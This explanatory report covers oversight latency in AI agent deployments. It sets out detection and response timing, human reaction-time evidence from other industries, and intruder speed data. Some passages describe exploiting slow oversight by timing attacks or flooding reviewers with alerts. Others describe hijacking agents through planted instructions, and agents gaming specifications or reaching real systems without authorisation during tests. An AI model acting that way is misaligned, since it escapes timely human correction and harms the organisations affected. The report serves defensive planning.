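# How attackers exploit the delay in human oversight of AI agents

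## What is oversight latency, and how can an attacker use it?

Oversight latency is the time between when a computer system starts a harmful action and when human intervention takes effect. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its customer records. At 2:00 a.m. the agent begins copying those records to an outside server. Monitoring software raises an alert at 2:03, but the engineer on call is asleep. She has to wake up, log in and work out what is going on, so she doesn't cut off the agent's access until 2:31, 19 minutes after the copying finished.

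An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus the "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. Such a system has some discretion over what it does next, and organisations can run it with little or no human oversight.

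### Where the supervisor stands

A supervisor can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt it if necessary, or review the record afterwards. Practitioners call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists all three, along with oversight assisted by other AI systems.

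The choice of oversight method determines who bears the delay. If the agent needs approval before it acts, it waits while the engineer sleeps. The company loses some hours of work, but its customers are unaffected, provided that she reads the request when she wakes up. If someone watches the agent as it works, they have to step in before the harm is done, and the company in the example was too late. With a weekly review, a harmful action can continue for most of a week before anyone looks, which is tolerable if documents were misfiled but doesn't help if they were stolen.

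Real products combine the positions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It also required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declined some high-risk tasks, as Casper and colleagues describe.

Requiring approval before every action slows the agent down and can make human review less careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who face a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends holding back only the action that awaits approval and whatever depends on its result, while the rest of the job continues. This reduces the time lost to waiting but doesn't improve the quality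 of the review.

### From the first copied record to the halt

Oversight latency has five stages: detection, notification, acknowledgement, decision and halt. Detection ends when a monitor or a person registers that something is wrong. Notification ends when the alert reaches a specific person, and acknowledgement ends when that person takes it up. The decision includes understanding what the alert means, which can take longer than choosing what to do. The halt lasts from the order to stop until the agent stops. In the example, detection took three minutes and the other four stages took twenty-eight.

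Halting an agent takes time, and any other agents it has started can keep working after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that a coordinating agent pass any shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

All five stages must be finished before the point of no return, after which stopping the system no longer prevents the harm. Physical security uses a similar idea. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text on guarding nuclear sites, describes an intruder moving along a route with sensors on it. The "critical detection point" is the last sensor at which the guards still need less time to arrive than the intruder needs to finish. An alarm from any later sensor comes too late, however accurate it is, so Sandia's measure of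 the chance of interrupting the intruder counts detection only up to that point. In the 2 a.m. case, the copying took twelve minutes and everything after detection took twenty-eight. A better detector could not have saved the full set of records, because the alarm would have had to sound at 1:44, sixteen minutes before the agent did anything wrong.

Process engineers have their own version of this concept, called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A note to the definition adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough even under worst-case conditions.

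The point of no return depends on the type of harm and sometimes on who is harmed. It came seconds after 2:00 for the customer whose record left first and at 2:12 for the last customer in the file, so a halt at 2:06 would have spared roughly half of them. Deletion is easier to reverse than copying, because a company with good backups can restore what it lost. Some developers are trying to make agents' actions easier to reverse too. Casper and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. A working undo delays the point of no return, which gives operators more time to respond. But it cannot make leaked information secret again, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail where an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible.

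### Schwartau's rule

The security consultant Winn Schwartau compressed the race into one line. According to Schwartau's *Time Based Security* (1999) and the articles that followed it, a system is secure when

P > D + R

In Schwartau's model, P is protection time, or how long the defences hold off an attacker. D is detection time, and R is reaction time, which runs from detection until the defenders have stopped the attack.

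The standard illustration is a jewellery shop, which Schwartau describes in an article for Cyber Defense Magazine. A plate-glass window doesn't delay a robber with a hammer, so P is zero. Sensors detect the breakage within a second, and the robbers assume that the police need two minutes to arrive. The rule fails, leaving an "exposure time" of D + R, here 121 seconds. The owner can then ask how much jewellery people could carry off in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau supposes that it takes ten seconds to detect an attack, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and two minutes to fix the problem, a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. Schwartau concedes that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from five o'clock on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

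Applied to an AI agent, D + R is oversight latency, and P is the time from the start of the harmful action to the point of no return. The agent usually doesn't have to break through any defenses. In the example, the company had given the agent the right to read customer records, so their only protection was the twelve minutes that copying takes. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes what is in effect an updated form of the rule, which compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time that the alert and the stop mechanism need, under a realistic workload that includes several agents running at once. The shortest time matters because oversight that is fast enough to stop the average agent can still be too slow to stop the fastest one.

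The rule has weaknesses, and Schwartau admits some of them. Nobody knows P for a computer network, so the article conservatively sets it to zero. No network can then satisfy the inequality, so it becomes a way to estimate damage, which is still useful but more limited.

D and R also vary enormously, and records of them are poor. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, searched a public database of 5,856 breach reports for the times in the rule. Of the 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware, only 150 had an exact time to discovery. Those times averaged 198 days and ranged from ten hours to six years. Only five entries gave an exact time for the data theft. Four of those also gave a definite discovery time, and in all four the data was stolen before the victim noticed. These are publicly disclosed breaches from 2016 and earlier, so the averages are a poor guide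 to AI agents. The spread is more useful, because when one term can differ by a factor of thousands between incidents, a defender can satisfy the rule in theory and still fail it regularly.

Some harms are complete at the first action, such as a payment that nobody can recall or a password posted on a public page. P is zero in these cases, and since detection and reaction always take some time, a supervisor who waits for the action will be too late to prevent the harm. Google said that its Gemini model, which reached the systems of three real organisations during a 2026 security test, stopped in every case, but Raftari observes that it stopped only after the unauthorised access had happened. The supervisor has to act earlier, by deciding beforehand whether to approve the action or by making it impossible. In its guidance on agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks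 for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

### How attackers use the delay

Schwartau's formula treats the three times as properties of the defence. An attacker can change all of them.

One way to exploit the delay is to finish the attack before anyone can respond. The robbers in the jewellery shop give themselves two minutes because they have estimated that the police will take longer. In terms of the rule, they shorten P.

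An attacker can also choose a moment when response is slow, which lengthens R without requiring the attacker to act faster. Farhang and Grossklags open with an example of slow response. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The hijacking was detected almost immediately because the co-pilot announced it to ground control. But the Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends.

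The remaining way is to exhaust the reviewers' attention with alerts and requests until they respond late or approve without reading. This lengthens detection and decision. Unlike speed or timing, it also defeats approval beforehand, because a tired reviewer can approve anything. Casper and colleagues report that draft guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency and research by a Chinese standards committee both treat the exploitation of human overseers' cognitive limits as a distinct risk of agents. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, mostly about military decisions, argues that a reviewer who merely signs off adds latency without reducing the risk.

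### Who or what causes the harm

The word "attacker" fits some of these situations better than others. The harm may come from an outside intruder who breaks into the company's systems and works directly against its defenders, with or without AI tools.

It may also come from someone who never enters those systems. In what NIST calls agent hijacking, an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent is likely to read. NIST warned that many agents were vulnerable to this. The agent then does the damage using permissions its owner granted. Because the activity comes from an authorised account, monitors probably take longer to detect it than they would a stranger's.

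There may also be no attacker, only an agent that pursues its task by means its owner would have forbidden. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, warns of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective by using a loophole its user never wanted it to use. Raftari compares incidents in which agents under test broke into real companies' systems, and concludes that persistent pursuit of a narrow goal can be enough to cause severe harm, even without a broad hostile aim.

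Any of the three could have produced the log from 2 a.m., and the log alone would not show whether anybody had used the delay. Someone uses the delay deliberately when they time or pace an action according to what they know or guess about the response. An intruder who waits for a public holiday is using it deliberately, but an agent that copies files at full speed simply because that is how software works is not, even if it finishes long before anyone wakes up. The Geneva hijacking is a warning against inferring intent from timing alone. The hour suited the co-pilot very well, but nothing in Farhang and Grossklags's account suggests that he chose it for that reason.

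The hour of an incident is also weak evidence that an attacker or an agent chose it. Office hours cover about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that runs around the clock and goes wrong at random will do so outside office hours about 76% of the time. To show that the timing was deliberate, an investigator needs a share of incidents outside office hours well above 76%, or plans, messages or recorded reasoning that refer to the people on duty.

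The distinction also changes what a defender should do. If harm simply happens faster than people can respond, any cut in the usual response time reduces the damage from gradual harms such as copying. A deliberate attacker will look for the hour of the week when the response is slowest, so a company that halves its response time during the day but not on Sunday night may have gained no protection against that attacker.

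## How long do people take to notice, decide and intervene?

The engineer in the 2 a.m. example took 28 minutes to go from the alert to the halt. Most studies measure only part of that interval, so the evidence comes from people who do parts of the same job, such as radar operators, drivers of automated cars, reactor crews and security analysts. Their times range from under a second to more than a day, and the fastest are mostly from people who already know what to do.

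### Noticing

A supervisor who watches an agent work has to stay alert for something that rarely happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem during the Second World War for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how efficiently its radar operators worked. In his test, participants watched a pointer jump forward on a blank dial about once a second. At rare and irregular intervals the pointer jumped twice as far, and they had to press a button. A session typically lasted two hours, and people noticed markedly fewer double jumps after the first half hour. Radar operators became about 10 to 15% less efficient in the same time, and the air force shortened their shifts.

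Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the major laboratory work on it to Mackworth's 1948 study, and *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) ranks it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. According to the research summary in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (2021), the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15, and it comes sooner when the task is harder.

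Researchers still dispute the cause of this decline. Tired watchers may become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or they may see the jump as well as before but want to be surer before they press the button. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes research that attributes much of the decline to this growing reluctance, and connects it with motivation and effort. A company that employs supervisors can make a reluctant watcher more willing to speak up, for instance by not penalising false alarms, but someone who no longer sees the signal probably needs to rest or be replaced.

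Mackworth's test measured whether people noticed a signal, not how long they took. When signs of trouble recur, a person who misses one may catch a later one, so the miss becomes a delay. Suppose an agent's log shows one sign every ten minutes. A watcher who catches 80% of them will miss three in a row 0.8% of the time, and a watcher who catches 70% will do so 2.7% of the time. A drop of ten percentage points therefore more than triples the chance of a half-hour delay. These figures assume that misses are independent, so they probably understate the chance of a long delay, since a drowsy watcher is likely to miss several signs in succession.

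Monitoring software takes over some of this work, as it did at 2:03 in the example. Boredom doesn't affect it, but a person still has to read its reports and act on them.

### Taking over from a machine

Many studies of partly self-driving cars have measured how fast a person can take back control from automation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from when the car asks the driver to take over, or a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

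The studies yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers with a phone or other device in their hands took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers who had already been through one takeover were one second faster at the next. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had a longer time budget, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown.

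A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds for one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds for another, and the review's overall average is 1.14 seconds. According to the review, researchers have not agreed on a takeover time that applies to all situations.

Drivers' three-second takeover times don show that a person can stop a misbehaving agent as quickly. A driver is already in the seat with the controls within reach, and usually has only to brake or steer. Many participants also faced several takeovers in one experiment and so could expect the next. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the request. By contrast, an engineer diagnosing an unfamiliar fault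 can press a stop button in a moment but may take an hour to work out whether to press it.

A quick reaction can also be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Similarly, an engineer might rush to cut off an agent's access halfway through a legitimate database change, leaving the records inconsistent.

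*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, normally allows people half an hour to respond to an unexpected fault, but it accepts that a crane driver might react faster. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. An agent's supervisor is in the same position only if they are already watching, the alert is unambiguous and stopping is always safe. An engineer woken at 2 a.m. by an alert that an agent is copying data has to log in and then find out whether the copying is theft or a scheduled backup.

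### Diagnosing a reactor fault

Nuclear regulators don't rely on operators to respond to serious faults in the first half hour. Under the principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, the safety system should start automatically. WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, has a similar rule for existing reactors. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ONR quotes, gives 30 minutes as an example of the minimum time to allow for operators to act in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

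Of the two European rules, WENRA's counts from the event that causes the fault, and ONR's counts from when the instruments show the operator that a safety system is needed. If the instruments take ten minutes to show the problem, a crew under WENRA's rule has 20 of its 30 minutes left to think, while a crew under ONR's rule still has all 30.

ONR's guide gives the crew at least 30 minutes after the warning to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, or longer if analysis suggests they need it. The plant's safety case, the document that justifies its design, may rely on them to begin acting only after that time. They must finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state.

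Suppose the warning appears one minute after the fault, and a crew needs 20 minutes to diagnose it and five to act. They would probably finish at minute 26, but the designers have to plan for minute 36. If the safety system must start by minute 35, the designers can't rely on the crew and should make the system automatic. If the control room directs an action elsewhere on the site, the designers must also add the time to pass on the instruction and walk to the equipment.

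The half-hour rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, a time that would differ between plants and events. When engineers are estimating the probability of accidents rather than setting the basic design, ONR tells them to use realistic times instead.

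In a 1982 assessment described in *Item B-17*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff used these figures to decide how urgently to pursue new rules, and they called the uncertainties very large. The NRC eventually closed the matter without new requirements because plants had since improved their training and emergency procedures.

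American nuclear plants have their own standard for operator actions, ANSI/ANS-58.8. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that the 1984 edition set simple timing tests, which designers used early in a plant's design to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically. The next edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specified how much time had to be available before a safety analysis could count on a human action. The current edition, the society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the time requirements for manual actions. Anyone who relies on a person to halt an AI agent could do the same by running drills and recording the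 times.

None of these rules keeps operators from acting early. Under ONR's guidance, they may start a safety system before it starts itself and step in if it fails, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. A company could likewise let its engineers stop an agent at any time, but the agent's safety shouldn't depend on their doing so in the first half hour.

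### Deciding while alarms keep arriving

Chemical plants and refineries have tried to work out how many alarms one operator can handle. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Bill Hollifield, a consultant who sits on the alarm committee of the International Society of Automation, breaks handling an alarm into five steps. The operator has to detect the alarm, investigate its cause, choose an action, carry it out and watch the process to make sure it worked.

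On that basis, Hollifield considers one alarm every ten minutes (about 150 a day) likely to be acceptable, and two the most an operator can manage. ISA, whose standard 18.2 is the main American guidance on the subject, gives the same limits by the hour: fewer than six alarms are very likely acceptable, about twelve are the maximum, and more than 30 are very likely too many. ISA adds that not everyone agrees with these numbers.

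The British counterpart is EEMUA's Publication 191 (fourth edition, 2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives its benchmark as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The industry calls anything beyond that an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

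These limits give the operator ten minutes per alarm at the acceptable rate and one minute at the threshold of a flood. Human Factors 101 quotes a count of 8,500 alarms in a twelve-hour shift from an Esso incident, which leaves about five seconds for each.

How long an operator takes to handle an alarm depends on how much they have to work out. Hollifield compares two cases. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can deal with several such alarms in ten minutes. If the level is too high in a tank with three pipes leading in and three leading out, one or more of the six flows could be wrong. The operator has to compare the trends with what they should be at that point in the process, and might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. An alert that an AI agent has exceeded its spending limit is like the pump alarm, while an alert that it is reading an unusual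 number of files is like the tank alarm.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed an alarm flood. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several failures that made one another worse. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave the operators no overview of the process, and there were so many alarms that they responded less effectively. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

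The operators at Milford Haven were present and working on the problem, so faster reactions to individual alarms might not have saved the plant. They needed to recognise that the whole unit was in trouble, which was hard to see from a stream of separate alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have enough time to carry out their response before the plant's condition escalates. For an AI agent, that means counting the time someone needs to see what several alerts have in common. They need this time even when every alert is genuine, and false alerts make the connection harder to see.

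### Investigating and containing a security alert

A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's security alerts and responds to them, does the job closest to supervising an AI agent, but its response times are the least well documented. Many of the published figures come from surveys in which managers report on their own teams, or from companies that sell ways to respond faster. Internal records may also be rough, since *SOC Survey 2025* (2025), from the training organisation SANS, reports that the typical centre still compiles its metrics by hand.

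AirMDR's *The Lean Security Team Index* (2026) surveyed 141 technology and security leaders at companies with 100 to 2,000 employees. Of these, 77% said their teams triage new alerts within an hour. Triage is only a first look that sorts alerts by urgency, so the harmful activity may well continue after it. 88% of respondents also said they had too few staff for the work.

After triage, an analyst investigates the alert. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) puts the average investigation at roughly 75 minutes, so an analyst who did nothing else could complete about six in an eight-hour shift. Teams that use AI reported saving about a third of that time on average, which would bring it down to about 50 minutes. If an alert waits half an hour for triage and then takes the average time to investigate, 105 minutes pass before anybody orders a halt. The engineer in the 2 a.m.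 example was faster, taking 28 minutes including the time to wake up.

Containment means cutting off the intruder or the compromised account, which corresponds to halting an agent. For 2024, the security company ReliaQuest reported a mean time to contain of 6.3 hours without automation and "as little as 3 minutes" for customers who used it. The announcement of its 2026 report, *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes*, gives averages of 16 hours without automation and four minutes with it. A second version of the announcement says "up to 16 hours on average", which is vaguer.

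ReliaQuest sells automated response, and it doesn't say when timing starts for either year's figures. The 16 hours include the time before anyone noticed the attack only if timing starts at the first malicious action rather than at the alert. The rise from 6.3 to 16 hours could reflect different customers or a different definition, so it is weak evidence that people became slower. The comparison may also overstate how much faster automation is, because companies are more likely to automate their response to alerts where the right action is obvious.

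SANS's *2026 ITDR Report* (2026) surveyed organisations about identity attacks, such as stolen logins. These are relevant because a hijacked agent also acts through a valid account. The main text reports that 68% of organisations detect such attacks within 24 hours and 55% contain them in that time, but a summary box on the same page gives 55% as the figure for detection. If the main text is right, nearly half of the organisations leave an attacker with a working account for more than a day.

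### The slowest cases

An average response time can look safe even when some responses are dangerously slow. Zhang and colleagues warn that crash risk depends on outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, rather than on the mean. The studies they pooled also left out drivers who never reacted, so the published averages are too low.

People can respond quickly and still be slow to regain control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed drivers as they pressed a button to take over and then regained control of the vehicle. They took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button, and never more than 5.55. Regaining control took another 3.89 seconds on average, but 21.20 in the slowest case. Someone who timed only the button press would have thought that every driver was ready within six seconds. A security team makes the same mistake if it measures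 how fast analysts acknowledge an alert but not how fast they stop the activity.

Hollifield shows that a plant's average alarm rate can look acceptable even when it has alarm floods. Over one week, a plant averages 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every ten minutes, which is well within the guidance. But the week includes one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If operators miss everything above ten alarms in ten minutes, they miss 182 alarms. The two floods take up only 0.7% of the week, so the plant would meet the target in Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* of being in flood less than 1% of the time. It would fail another target in the same table, a maximum of ten alarms in any ten minutes.

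An average response time can also hide slow responses. Suppose a team answers 95 out of 100 alerts in five minutes and the other five in eight hours. Its average is about 29 minutes. If the harm takes 30 minutes to complete, the average is just within the limit, but the team is too late for one alert in twenty. Training that cuts the routine responses from five minutes to two lowers the average to 26 minutes but prevents no additional harm. The eight-hour cases may be alerts that arrive at night or at the weekend. If the team answered those within 25 minutes, every response would be in time.

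The table lists the main figures by stage. The design rules are assumptions engineers are willing to make, not measurements of how long operators took.

| Stage | Time | When the clock starts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a rare signal | Performance declines within 20–35 minutes, half of the loss in the first 15 | Start of the watch | Experiments, summarised in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* |
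| Taking over a car | Group means of 0.69–19.79 seconds, average 2.72 | Takeover request or visible hazard | Experiments, pooled by Zhang and colleagues |
| Regaining control of the car | 0.05–21.20 seconds, average 3.89 | Press of the takeover button | Experiment, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* |
| Handling one plant alarm | About 10 minutes at the acceptable rate | Alarm | Design rule, Hollifield |
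| Diagnosing a reactor fault | At least 30 minutes | Warning to the operator (ONR) or initiating event (WENRA) | Design rule, ONR |
| Triaging a security alert | Within an hour at 77% of small teams | Arrival of the alert | Operating practice, self-reported to AirMDR |
| Investigating a security alert | About 75 minutes on average | Not given with the figure | Operating practice, self-reported to Prophet Security |
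| Containing an attack by hand | Averages of 6.3 hours (2024) and 16 hours (2026 report) | Not given with the figures | Operating records of a vendor, ReliaQuest |
| Containing an attack with automation | As little as 3 minutes (2024), average of 4 minutes (2026 report) | Not given with the figures | Operating records of a vendor, ReliaQuest |
| Containing an identity attack | Within 24 hours at 55% of organisations | Not given with the figure | Operating practice, self-reported to SANS |

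## How fast do intruders move and steal data?

Security teams that work by hand often need hours to contain an attack. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly intruders act. Several security companies report each year how quickly intruders acted in the incidents they handled, and their 2026 reports mostly describe attacks from 2025.

### Reaching a second computer

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another system in the same network. A team that stops an intruder before that move has only one computer to clean up. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that tracks attackers, compares defenders to security guards in a lobby. If someone gets past the guards and into the lift, the guards have to search floor by floor to find out what the person touched.

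CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes and a record of 27 seconds. The average covers only financially motivated attackers, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026), so it leaves out spies. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, ReliaQuest, 2026) reports an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes, from thousands of incidents.

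CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in breakout speed since 2024, while ReliaQuest found that breakouts were only 29% quicker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Much of the gap comes from how the companies calculate the change. CrowdStrike's percentage is a gain in speed, which puts its 2024 average at about 48 minutes (29 minutes × 1.65). ReliaQuest's is probably a cut in time, which also gives about 48 minutes (34 minutes ÷ 0.71). As cuts in time, the two figures are 40% and 29%.

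Two companies with different customers got about the same average for 2024 and similar ones for 2025, so half an hour is a fairly credible average for criminal break-ins that reach a second computer. CrowdStrike's fastest time is about a ninth of ReliaQuest's, although their averages differ by only five minutes.

### Getting data out

Moving to a second computer does the victim little harm in itself, but data theft is harder to undo. The most quoted figure for its speed comes from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which found that attackers "in the fastest cases" stole data 72 minutes after first gaining access, four times faster than a year earlier.

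SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* and KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) both report that the fastest 25% of intrusions reached exfiltration in 72 minutes, down from 285. The 72 minutes could be the slowest time within that quarter or the quarter's average, but either way at least three-quarters of the intrusions took that long or longer. Because the figure measures the time until theft began, stopping an intrusion a minute later could still have saved some of the data.

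In the previous section's example of triage and investigation, nobody ordered a halt until 105 minutes after the alert. Even if the alert had sounded the moment the intruder got in, an intruder in the fastest quarter would typically have begun taking data half an hour before that order.

Some thefts were far quicker. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, hackers exfiltrated data within four minutes of getting in, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The fastest exfiltration ReliaQuest recorded took six minutes, compared with 4 hours and 29 minutes in 2024. A team that spends its first hour on triage cannot prevent thefts this fast.

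### Staying for weeks

Other intruders try to stay unnoticed for as long as possible. Dwell time is the time an intruder is present before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measured a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean operatives who had taken IT jobs under false identities. One espionage tool stayed in place for nearly 400 days.

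Google Cloud attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the long espionage and North Korean cases. A larger share of those would raise the median even if defenders caught each kind of intruder as quickly as before, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got worse at noticing. Organisations also found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43%.

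A short dwell time can also mean that the attackers finished quickly. A gang that demands a ransom reveals itself, so its dwell time ends once the damage is done.

An intruder might reach a second computer at minute 29, start copying files in the second hour and still be there two weeks later, so the same intrusion can have a half-hour breakout time and a two-week dwell time. Schwartau's rule requires protection time to exceed detection time plus reaction time, and dwell time is the detection term. If detection takes 14 days, a team that cuts its reaction from 16 hours to four minutes shortens the total by less than 5%. Faster containment helps mainly when an intrusion is detected early.

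Palo Alto Networks found that in many cases the victim's logs already contained evidence of the attack, but defenders had to piece it together from several disconnected sources while the attack was under way.

Mandiant also timed hand-offs between criminal groups. One group often specialises in getting in and then passes its access to another, which carries out the ransomware attack or does other serious damage. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the hand-off was more than eight hours. By 2025 it had fallen steadily to 22 seconds, a decline that SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also describes. Google Cloud says more cautiously that the hand-off "sometimes occurs in less than 30 seconds".

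According to Kutscher, the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in itself, so the second group can start work whenever it likes, not necessarily within 22 seconds. Defenders can no longer count on a delay between the two groups. When that delay was eight hours, a team could leave a minor malware alert for a few hours and still remove the first group before the second arrived. Kutscher now advises teams to treat such alerts as signs that a worse intrusion is about to follow.

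| Source | What it timed | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to second system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Financially motivated attackers, 2025 |
| Feminella and Keyes | First access to second system | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes | ReliaQuest customers, 2025 |
| Feminella and Keyes | First access to exfiltration | Fastest 6 minutes | ReliaQuest customers, 2025 |
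| Palo Alto Networks | First access to exfiltration | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | Over 750 major incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Kutscher | First access to detection | Median 14 days, or 122 for espionage | Mandiant investigations, 2025 |
| Kutscher | Break-in to hand-off between groups | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant investigations, 2025 |

### How far to trust the figures

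All of these companies sell protection against the attacks they time. This conflict of interest is easiest to see at ReliaQuest, which advertises its average containment time of four minutes as "fast enough to counter the most rapid breakouts". The fastest breakout also took four minutes, so the average doesn't support that claim. Some responses must take longer than the average, and if ReliaQuest starts timing at the alert, the intruder already has a head start.

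Each company also sees only its own cases. Unit 42's are major incidents in which the victim called for help, and CrowdStrike's figures come from its proprietary intelligence, which outsiders can't check. If defenders stop an intruder on the first computer, there is no breakout time to record, so the averages cover only attackers who got further. This probably makes intruders look more successful than they are.

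Slow intrusions are likely to be missing from the average breakout time too, because timing an intrusion requires a record of when it began. Kutscher points out that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so they have no record of the first access by an intruder who has been inside for 400 days. Nobody can calculate a breakout time without that record, and leaving out such cases makes the average look faster.

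A few very slow intruders can greatly raise an average like ReliaQuest's 34 minutes. If one intruder in a thousand waited 30 days before moving to a second system, that case alone would add 43 minutes. Yet Feminella and Keyes also describe state-backed operations that last for months. Either those intruders moved quickly and then stayed, or ReliaQuest left the slowest ones out. ReliaQuest could have avoided this problem by reporting a median, which a few very long cases hardly affect.

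The record times are the weakest evidence of a trend because each is a single case. A company that watches more customers will tend to find a faster case even if attackers haven't changed. The fastest exfiltration ReliaQuest reported was about 45 times faster than the one a year earlier, while the average breakout time it reported fell by less than a third. One unusual case is a more likely explanation than attackers in general becoming 45 times faster.

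Defenders still have to plan for fast cases, since a response quick enough for the average intruder can be too slow for many others. The most useful figure here is the one for the fastest quarter, which suggests that a team whose whole response takes 72 minutes will be too late to stop the theft from starting in up to one in four serious intrusions. The companies would help their customers more by publishing the share of intruders who broke out within five, fifteen and sixty minutes.

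### What did AI change?

The companies disagree about how much AI contributed to the faster times in 2025. Palo Alto Networks credits AI with shortening attacks and says attackers used it for reconnaissance, phishing and writing scripts. ReliaQuest credits both automation and AI, and says that 80% of ransomware groups used one or both, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That figure doesn't show how many groups used language models rather than the ordinary scripts that criminals have used for years.

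Another, simpler explanation from Feminella and Keyes is that in 47% of ReliaQuest's incidents, the intruder had a highly privileged account from the start and could skip the slow work of gaining more access. Kutscher, whose company investigated many of 2025's serious breaches, attributes the vast majority of that year's breaches to human and systemic failures rather than directly to AI.

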